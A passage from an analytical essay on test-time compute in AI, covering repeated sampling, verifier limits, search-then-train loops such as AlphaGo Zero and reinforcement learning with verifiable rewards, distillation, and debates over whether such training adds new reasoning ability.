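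So extra compute greatly improved the score of an older kind of model, though a Python interpreter and six days of work on the method also helped. Raising the score further this way would have been impractical. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million samples per puzzle, which is a billion tokens even at 500 tokens each. o3 scored 76% with six samples and about 335,000 tokens per puzzle.

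The comparison is rough because the two systems faced different sets of puzzles, o3 had practised on similar ones, and tokens from different models don't cost the same. Still, these differences probably don't account for a gap of about 3,000 times in tokens. Chollet's claim holds up well if it is about what anyone could afford, though it is too strong as a claim about what is possible.

Greenblatt's work also shows how much the result of such a test depends on the method. With the first version of the prompt and no repairs, GPT-4o would have needed an estimated 1.5 million samples to reach 50%, instead of 8,000. A careless test of an old model will therefore exaggerate the new model's improvement over it.

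Ord's 2025 analysis applied the same idea to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and the earlier Sonnet model that Ord assumed it was built from. Ord first estimated how much better the new model did when both wrote answers of the same length, then how much it gained by reasoning for longer:

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
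| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 |

Longer reasoning accounts for between 63% and 92% of the improvement, and Ord concludes that most of the gain requires extra compute for every answer. That is a fair conclusion about compute, but its implications for ability are less clear because, as Ord says, training also taught the model to make good use of reasoning chains up to 30 times as long. The older model might have gained much less from the same number of tokens. A test would give the older model 30 times the tokens in the best way available, such as a vote among 30 answers, and measure how much of the gap remained.

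### Has the curve changed shape or only moved?

Ord also proposed ways to recognise good progress on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis. One is a higher ceiling. If older systems level off at 40% however much they spend, and a new one levels off at 80%, the new one has clearly improved. Another is a steeper slope. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead, but at best pruning halves the exponent, so the same amount of computation lets the program look twice as far. Human experts set a high standard for slope, since their scores on a set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation group METR rose much more steeply with extra time than those of the AI models.

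Ord is less impressed by a curve that keeps its shape and moves left, since this only lowers costs by a constant factor. But that may be enough for a price forecast. If the curve moves left by a factor of 1,000, a success that cost $5,000 would cost $5. The curve's slope and ceiling matter more for problems that are still out of reach at any realistic budget.

There is some evidence of a higher ceiling. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that systems using a single chain of reasoning typically levelled off at around 30% on the original puzzles. The publicly released o3, a different model from the preview, reached 53% at its medium setting. Ord's impression from ARC Prize's leaderboard is that the slope usually stays the same from one model to the next.

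These comparisons need curves that cover overlapping ranges of budgets. Ord asked developers to plot each new model alongside its predecessor, brute force and people over the same range. Noam Brown, who is much more optimistic about test-time compute, also called for performance-versus-compute curves in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*.

### Who picks the answer, and how much that can contribute

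Solving a task in a thousand attempts is better evidence of ability if the model chooses its own final answer than if someone with the answer key chooses it. Mitchell and Lambert both understood o3's final answers to be the most common ones among its samples. Choosing the most common answer requires no outside information, and a single lucky answer among 1,024 samples would not be chosen. Greenblatt's programs were checked against outside information, but only the example grids, which human solvers can see too.

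Even a perfect judge could have contributed very little. Choosing one item from 1,024 supplies at most log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An answer grid of 10 by 10 cells in ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways, so picking out the right one takes

log₂(10^100) ≈ 332 bits.

If the model filled in grids at random, the chance that 1,024 samples would include the right one is about 1 in 10^97. To have a good chance, the model must give the right answer a probability of around one in 1,000 per attempt. The model's own guesses therefore have to supply about 322 of the 332 bits. The largest ARC grids, at 30 by 30 cells, would need almost 3,000 bits, and the choice among samples would still supply at most 10. Greenblatt made the same point informally when he said that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work.

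This calculation rules out only blind guessing, which was never a serious explanation. The puzzle itself excludes nearly all of the 10^100 grids. If the answer is the input grid with one shape recoloured, copying the input already supplies most of the bits. Suppose that a list of 1,000 stock rules contains the right one. A program that tries them all needs only about 10 bits to choose among them, which is as much as the selection can provide. Most of the information in such a program comes from whoever wrote the list. Pfister and Jud have this kind of brute force in mind, and the calculation does not rule it out.

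The calculation also does not show whether the model's good guesses come from reasoning or from memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a later technical report on the competition, argues that reasoning models' performance is still limited by what their knowledge covers. The 10-bit limit applies only to a single choice at the end. A guided search that keeps the best of eight options at each of 100 steps could receive up to 300 bits from the scorer. If o3 had worked as Chollet supposed, much of its success might have come from the scoring model.

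Ten bits is a small amount of information, but making up for it with repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Each bit the model lacks doubles the number of attempts it needs, so a model that is 10 bits short needs about 1,000 attempts instead of one. The calculation shows that the model has most of the information it needs, but not how hard the last few bits are to learn.

### The lookup-table machine

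In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of this problem, a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up every reply in a table. Its programmers have listed all the sensible conversations up to some length, and the machine finds one that matches what has been said so far. It would talk as well as a person, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Good answers are therefore not enough to establish intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces them.

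The computer scientists Stuart Shieber and Scott Aaronson have replied with an argument from computational complexity, the study of how the resources needed for a problem grow with its size. Block's table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If sensible English leaves about one bit of choice per character, there are about 10^301 possible conversations of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. No real machine could hold a long conversation by looking up replies in such a table, so a machine that does hold one must be doing something cleverer. The resources a system uses are therefore part of the evidence for its intelligence.

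By that standard, o3's 1,024 attempts are nowhere near exhaustive search. But the complexity argument is about growth, and a single score on puzzles of roughly one size is little evidence of how costs would grow on larger problems. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* points out that larger tasks take more work from people too, so rising costs are not in themselves a bad sign. The same post suggests that on some easily checked tasks, such as formal proofs, AI systems could keep improving with more compute but at an exponential disadvantage to people. We could test for this by dividing the cost of using an AI system by the cost of paying a person, on longer and longer tasks. If that ratio stays level, the system is probably doing something more efficient than brute force. If it multiplies with each increase in length, success on short tasks is a poor guide to when long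 ones will become affordable.

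## Experiments that give a fixed model more attempts

Researchers can separate the effect of extra compute from that of a better model by keeping the model fixed and varying only how many attempts it makes or how long it searches. Brown and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Their models are long out of date, but the experiment shows how much extra attempts alone can improve results, and other researchers still reanalyse its data.

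### What repeated attempts achieved in 2024

The team drew up to 10,000 independent solutions to each problem, all from the same prompt, and measured coverage. Two of the five tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH, contain school mathematics questions. MiniF2F requires formal proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify, CodeContests has problems from programming competitions, and SWE-bench Lite has real issues from software projects that a model must fix by editing the code. Each attempt on SWE-bench Lite is a long exchange between the model and a program that lets it read and edit files, so the team stopped at 250 attempts per issue.

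| Test | Model | Coverage with few attempts | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% (1 attempt) | 56% (250) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% (1 attempt) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | every Pythia model | 0% | 0% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% (1 attempt) | 57% (10,000) |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% (100 attempts) | 98.44% (10,000) |

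The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 43% of the issues. DeepSeek, a weaker model, reached 56% with repeated attempts, but the comparison favors it because the same unit tests both selected its successful attempts and graded them, while the 43% system had to submit a single solution.

The attempts were also cheap, at 0.72 cents each. Five attempts per issue solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. With the same supporting software, one attempt per issue by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. Even 250 DeepSeek attempts cost only $1.80 per issue, so taking many samples is not always expensive. But the cost per solved issue rose steeply, from about 12 cents for those DeepSeek solved in five attempts to about $6.70 for each additional one it solved by going to 250.

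Pythia's results on CodeContests show how much the gains from sampling depend on a model's training. Brown and colleagues suspected that the Pythia models had seen too little code. On MATH, even the 160-million-parameter model reached 57%, though lucky guesses may account for part of that because MATH answers are often short. The team checked some solutions by hand, but those came from a much stronger model on easier questions.

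### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 126 of the 128 MATH problems, but picking out the correct answers was difficult. Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% (about 53 of the 128 problems).

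In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the same samples. Llama solved MATH problems in 27% of its attempts on average, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, and a vote cannot select an answer that rare. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems. Judges also share mistakes, and on a related set of 500 questions, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Adding judges can therefore make the accepted answers less accurate, which happens when a majority vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

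Small experiments can hide a verifier's errors. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, that the verifier accepts right answers at a rate τ and wrong ones at a rate f, and that the system submits one accepted answer at random. After N attempts, the chance that it submits a right answer is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p).

The success rate can't exceed a / s, the share of accepted answers that are right. If p is 1% and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, ten attempts succeed 9.2% of the time, close to the 9.6% that a perfect verifier would give. With 1,000 attempts, the success rate has leveled off at 50%, while a perfect verifier would give more than 99.9%.

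Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for computer programs. They had several models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They kept the programs that passed the original unit tests and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Of these programs, the ones from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. One program that failed was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's score with a single attempt, so even unlimited sampling could not have raised them to that score.

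Extra attempts can even do harm if mistakes are serious enough. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Models solve the easy tasks in their first few attempts, and a program that passes the tests for one of the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be wrong. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and it would disappear with a proof checker. On a benchmark with loose checks, though, a weak model's coverage overstates what the model can do. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but Iyengar found that the tests for three sets of programming problems accepted a larger share of those wrong programs.

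Newer systems still have trouble identifying their best answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let recent models submit answers repeatedly in one long run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, further submissions raised the share of runs with a right answer by 25.2 percentage points if the model was told after each one whether it was right, and by 9.3 points if it was not. The researchers normally gave credit for the best submission in a run. Counting only the first or the last lowered scores on most tests, and on a set of medical questions, models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, having another language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some tests.

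### Greenblatt's programs for the ARC puzzles

Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC puzzle. Running them on the examples that come with the puzzle was an imperfect check, but it was enough. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* reports that each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, better prompts and clearer descriptions of the grids raised the score from 25% to 30%. Pooling about 5,000 programs from several prompts gave 37%, and asking GPT-4o to repair its most promising programs brought the score to 50%.

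Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without repairs would have taken 100,000 programs with the best prompt, about 12 times as many as he used. The score is uncertain by about five points because he tested only 100 puzzles. ARC Prize reports 43% for a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

Some of those thousands of attempts made up for weaknesses that had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o could not read the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12 cells, and its programs were often off by one cell. A model with better vision might have needed far fewer attempts without being any better at working out rules. The cost could then fall quickly, but that would be weak evidence of progress in reasoning. Greenblatt argued that competitions should allow more computation because a method that costs ten times as much as human labour will probably cost far less within a few years.

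### How much training is a search worth?

To predict a better-trained model's ability from a result that took heavy sampling or search, we need to know how much training could replace the extra computation. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with the AlphaZero method, in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of a tree search. He varied the size of the search tree during matches from one position to 512. Ten times as much training compute allowed a search about 15 times smaller at the same playing strength. At that rate, replacing a 1,000-fold increase in search would take about 350 times as much training compute.

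Results that look like random guessing do not show that a system is guessing when it plays. In Hex, a network with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games, as would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Jones thought this could be a coincidence. Even if it is not, the pattern came from compute used in training, not during play.

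For language models, the exchange rate depends on the difficulty of the question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, gave a model extra test-time compute on MATH and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. They equalised total compute, including training, so the small model could spend what it saved on training on longer searches. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can use

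M + 3 (M − 1) / R

times as many tokens per answer, where R is the number of tokens that the larger model would write in use divided by the number in its training data. With M at 14, the small model gets about 258 times as many tokens when R is 0.16, but only 16 times as many when R is 22.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions and when R was low, while the large model tended to do better on hard questions and when R was high. Extra test-time compute barely helped on the hardest questions. Snell and colleagues concluded that test-time and pretraining compute are not interchangeable one for one. Search therefore substituted well for training when a developer needed few answers and the questions were not too hard for the model. Those conditions are more typical of a demonstration than of cheap, widely used AI.

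The comparison leaves out some of the computation used for the small model. The team trained it to revise its answers or trained a second model to score its steps, and drew 2,048 samples per question to sort the questions by difficulty. Better search has since made up for larger differences in model size. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH questions. But the search relied on a scoring model that rated each step, so not all of the ability came from the small model.

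More recent models trade training compute for inference compute at a similar rate to Jones's networks on at least one test. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 operations used 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, and models trained with about 10^25 used 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders. Either figure falls within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated earlier. The ratio would be smaller in compute than in tokens if the better-trained models were also larger, because each of their tokens would take more compute.

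### Do newer models gain more from a bigger budget?

For a long time, AI agents gained little from larger token budgets on hacking tasks because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models from around November 2025 onward kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The gains were again log-linear, but a run with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

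A larger budget also lets a model complete longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this with the 80% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about two hours to 14 for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to four hours for another recent model. The best models gained far more hours, but the horizons grew by similar factors, about seven and six. Across models from the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

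The same post bears on whether the tokens an AI needs multiply as tasks get longer. It compares the time a person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to complete it, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. AISI fits a power law in which tokens grow as human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If this fit is right, agents use no more tokens per hour of human work on long tasks than on short ones, which is evidence against brute force. But AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which grow much faster than human time. The fit also uses only successful runs and mixes models of different ages, so it does not settle the question.

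McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests of skills other than hacking. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the typical level to the largest they tried. The last column converts this gain to a common scale.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
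|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

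The gain on TerminalBench was small mainly because the budget increased only slightly, and all six models were still improving when they reached the budget limit. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget. Extra computation seems to help most where a model can check its work, for instance by running code.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving, though this comparison is based on only 12 problems. Across the tests, newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving tasks more consistently. They also used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six tests. Overall, progress between generations on these tests expanded what models could do more than it reduced the computation needed for what they could already do.

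Newer models also benefit less from the many separate attempts that were so useful in 2024. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a success if any run found the answer. On all five tests, splitting the budget tended to help newer models less, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse than with one long run. This is partly because newer models solve more tasks on the first try. On SWE-Bench Pro, the six models' first submissions were right a little over half the time on average. That is close to DeepSeek's success rate with 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite in 2024, although the two tests contain different tasks.

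The evidence on plateaus is mixed. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated network attacks and reported log-linear gains with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on a 32-step attack with up to 100 million tokens, and the oldest and newest leveled off. The oldest seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

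Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus among the models of every half-year period and no consistent change in the gain per extra token, though the budget at which scores peaked generally grew. AISI's results are better evidence of what extra compute does for a given model, because AISI varied each model's budget, while Ruiloba Portilla compared the scores of different models. However, AISI's results are strongest for hacking, and AISI notes that results from METR suggest the gains may not extend to all software tasks.

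### Rare successes as a forecasting tool

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts usually scores zero on an ordinary test, and so does a model that will never solve it. Researchers can distinguish the two by sampling many more attempts. They can then track how the rare success rate changes as models grow and extrapolate it to a model not yet trained.

OpenAI did this before it finished training GPT-4. Its GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval based on smaller models, each trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula is the one that Brown and colleagues later borrowed for repeated attempts, with training compute C in place of the number of attempts:

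−(average of log success rate) = α C^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants. A success rate of zero has no logarithm, so the method works only on problems that every one of the smaller models solves at least once in a large number of samples. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group shown in the report and nearly as good for most of the others. The main miss was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

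Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, extended the idea to much rarer successes. They sampled from a small model until it had solved a problem a set number of times, then divided that number by the total number of attempts. A test with a fixed number of attempts can miss a very low success rate, but this method eventually measures any rate above zero, though lower rates take more attempts. Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models had been improving steadily in small ones. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the team predicted its score on programming problems to within 0.05%.

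These two forecasts are the most direct evidence for the view that rare successes today predict reliable ones later. But both were for larger models built in much the same way as the smaller ones, and Hu and colleagues' target model was much smaller than GPT-4. A new training method can break the trend. For instance, there was no sign in Greenblatt's curve for GPT-4o of how well o3 would do with six samples half a year later.

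The best way to forecast what the same model would do with a larger budget depends on how the system picks its answers. Iyengar's method, which models the verifier's errors from a small pilot, forecast better than simple curve-fitting when those errors limited the results, but was no better at predicting coverage alone. For agents that work on one task for millions of tokens, AISI still lists forecasting from runs with smaller budgets as an open question.

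## Experiments that train a model on the results of search

A developer can repeatedly train a model on the results of a compute-intensive search. The search produces better answers than the model usually gives, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives those answers directly. The next search starts from the improved model, whose better first guesses let the same amount of searching find better answers than before.

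One round of search followed by training is enough for a model to solve problems that search has already solved, using less compute. For progress to continue, the next round of search must also solve problems that the last one could not. Much of the disagreement about training language models is over whether training achieves both.

### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest example comes from the board game Go. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game without studying any human play, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and a forecast v of the result. A tree search uses these outputs to explore likely continuations, with 1,600 simulations per move during training, and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program plays a whole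 game against itself in this way, and the result z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's immediate choice of move towards the choice it reached after searching. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

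After 40 days of training, the full program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games. Without search, the network played its most probable move and had a rating of 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, was rated 3,144 and ran its search on 176 graphics chips. So within about two years, a network without search played nearly as well as a system that had needed a large search, and these ratings imply it would win about 37% of games against that system.

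This fits the hopeful reading of a success that took heavy computation. Yet search still added 2,130 Elo points to the final network. At that gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. The network alone never matched the network with search, because every improvement to the network also improved the search. Earlier levels of play came to need little computation, but the best play available still required search.

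Go is also unusually well suited to the method. The rules determine who won, a program can play millions of games, and playing against itself gives it an opponent of the right strength at every stage. The search provides a training target for every move, whereas a language model trained on checkable answers often gets only one right-or-wrong signal for thousands of tokens.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

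The usual form of the loop for language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). That average is the model's single-attempt score on the training problems. In common versions, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the better-than-average ones more probable and the rest less probable. Search here just means drawing several samples.

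In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised the score further, to 86.7%, so search still helped after training, as it had in Go. The model's answers also grew much longer during training, so the computation per success fell by less than the number of attempts did. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the reinforcement learning for R1, the finished model, cost about $1 million. Leading developers at the time often spent tens of millions on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

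This kind of training is slow on hard problems. If every answer in a group is wrong, none scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that group. With eight answers per problem, the number Yue and colleagues used in their own training runs, about 34% of groups contain at least one right answer when the model's success rate on the problem is 1 in 20. At a success rate of 1 in 2,000, only about one group in 250 does.

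A simple model of the difference in speed assumes that each problem has its own log-odds of success and that training on one problem doesn't help with any other. Gradient ascent on the average success rate then changes each problem's log-odds at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is that problem's success rate. This rate is tiny when p is tiny, so raising p from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2 takes about 80 times as long as raising it from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2. The developer therefore still pays for much of the search, but during training, when the cost can be spread over later uses. Real problems share skills, so training on easy ones can reduce the time needed to learn hard ones.

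### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model on a large model's outputs. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller open models on them. R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on the same competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with seven billion scored 55.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained directly with reinforcement learning, without distillation, scored 47.0%.

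A small model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, but it can still learn from a complete solution by predicting it token by token. That helps explain why distillation did better here. But distillation requires a model that can already solve the problem, and getting one may take a lot of compute. Distillation reduces the compute an ability requires but doesn't extend what the best model can do.

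Epoch AI compares how many tokens two models needed to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting used about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive. Outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction in tokens came from distillation, since OpenAI could also have improved the underlying model or trained it to reason more concisely.

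Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability suggests. It also expects that below some size a model can't be a strong general agent, however well its developer distils it. A cheap distilled model that matches an expensive one on a test may therefore do worse on other work.

### Does training only concentrate existing ability?

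Yue and colleagues raised the main doubt about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training, sampling many answers from each model. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on every test when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. For example, when both versions of a model with 32 billion parameters had 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the original solved about 9% more problems than the trained version.

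The same thing happened over the course of a single training run. The single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 samples fell. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved given many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ways to reason.

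Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems the original model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound from start to finish. The pattern was the same for computer programs, where lucky guesses are unlikely.

Another piece of their evidence is weaker. The team found that the original model gave high probabilities to the tokens in the trained model's answers, and inferred that it could easily have written those answers itself. But they checked only two problems and used a per-token average. An answer that repeats parts of the question contains many easily predicted tokens, which improve the average without making the whole answer more probable.

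Training can reduce coverage because a model's probabilities for all possible answers must add up to one. If training favours the method that works most often, it leaves less probability for unusual methods, one of which may be the only way to solve some hard problem. The trained models' answers were less varied than the original models' answers. Raising the temperature until they were equally varied recovered some of the lost coverage, but not all.

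### Why concentration would still lower the cost

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, training can let a model solve in a few attempts a problem that used to take many. Suppose that training changes the success rates in the earlier four-problem example from 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005 to 0.95, 0.6, 0.005 and zero. The single-attempt score rises from 14% to 39%, which the old model needed more than ten attempts per problem to match. At 1,000 attempts, however, coverage falls from 85% to 75%.

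This would roughly limit the gains from training to the old model's coverage. Training could bring the single-attempt score closer to that limit, but the next round of search would find little that the last one had missed, and progress would stall. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because its search improved along with its network.

The conversion was also far from complete. Yue and colleagues trained models with six reinforcement learning algorithms. On new problems from the same source as the training set, each trained model's single-attempt score was between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the original model's coverage at 256 samples. Better algorithms could therefore produce large gains with little extra compute. But since six different algorithms left almost the same gap, developers may not close it soon.

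Longer or better training could still raise this ceiling, since the finding by Yue and colleagues is about what models solve within a practical number of attempts. The February 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* includes the argument that reinforcement learning can't expand a model's abilities because it never introduces tokens that the original model could not have chosen. Taken literally, this rules out no abilities, since the original model could in principle have chosen any tokens.

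### Longer training and problems at the edge

*ProRL* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is the best-known reply. Liu and colleagues trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model had higher coverage on many tasks, and it solved some on which the starting model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, coverage stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

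The two results are therefore compatible. Many of the tests Yue and colleagues used were in mathematics, where their starting models could already solve most problems if given enough samples. On such tests, coverage can fall much further than it can rise. The survey similarly concludes from the wider debate that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at choosing correct answers to problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

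The survey also cites a formal result that algorithms of this family make no progress if the model never produces a right answer. This limit applies to the training problems as a whole, and skills learned on one problem can carry over to another. If the earlier eleven-step problem had 30 steps, a model that got each step right half the time would succeed about once in a billion attempts, too rarely to observe in practice. Training on shorter problems that raised the rate per step to 90% would raise the success rate to about 4%, without any training on the long problem. The original model's coverage would then have been a poor predictor of what training could achieve.

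*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) added a little guidance from a teacher model on problems at the boundary of the trained model's ability. This improved coverage at 256 samples more consistently than plain reinforcement learning did, but it is partly distillation, so it doesn't show that a model can extend its own abilities unaided. Decugis and colleagues roughly preserved the slope of the coverage curve without a teacher, by using a training method that gave more weight to hard problems. The losses Yue and colleagues measured therefore seem to be at least partly the fault of particular training methods, and a forecaster who treats them as a permanent limit is probably too pessimistic.

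### How much of the gain must be paid for each time?

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at greater length, so it can improve an answer while increasing the compute needed to produce it. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older Sonnet model at equal answer lengths and credited extra tokens with 82% of the gain on MATH level 5, 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on OTIS Mock AIME.

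In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg found a more even split using the same models. They estimated that the older model would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match the new one, with a plausible range of one to 100 times. By comparing Sonnet 3.7 with its extended thinking on and off, they attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. If the total gain is tenfold and the two factors multiply, each is about 3.2.

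Much of the disagreement is about how to classify the gain from longer answers. Even with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model. Ho and Berg counted the benefit of those tokens as training, while Ord counted it as test-time compute. On MATH level 5, Ord's 28-point gain from answers up to 30 times as long works out to about 19 points for each tenfold increase, so two to three times the tokens would add six to nine points. Counting those points as training raises training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which is close to an even split.

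Both estimates are uncertain. They assume that Sonnet 3.7 was built from the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic has not confirmed. If the new model also had a better base, training on reasoning accounts for even less of the improvement. Ord also assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of answer length, which can't continue past 100%, though he found that fitting curves instead still attributed the larger share of the improvement to longer answers. Both analyses cover only one early reasoning model from one company. Ord wanted to see how the split changes from one generation of reasoning models to the next, but releases differ in too many other ways for outsiders to measure it.

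Ord's percentages also show only how much of a new gain is expensive at release, not how long it stays expensive. A developer can use one model's long answers to train another to answer more briefly, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

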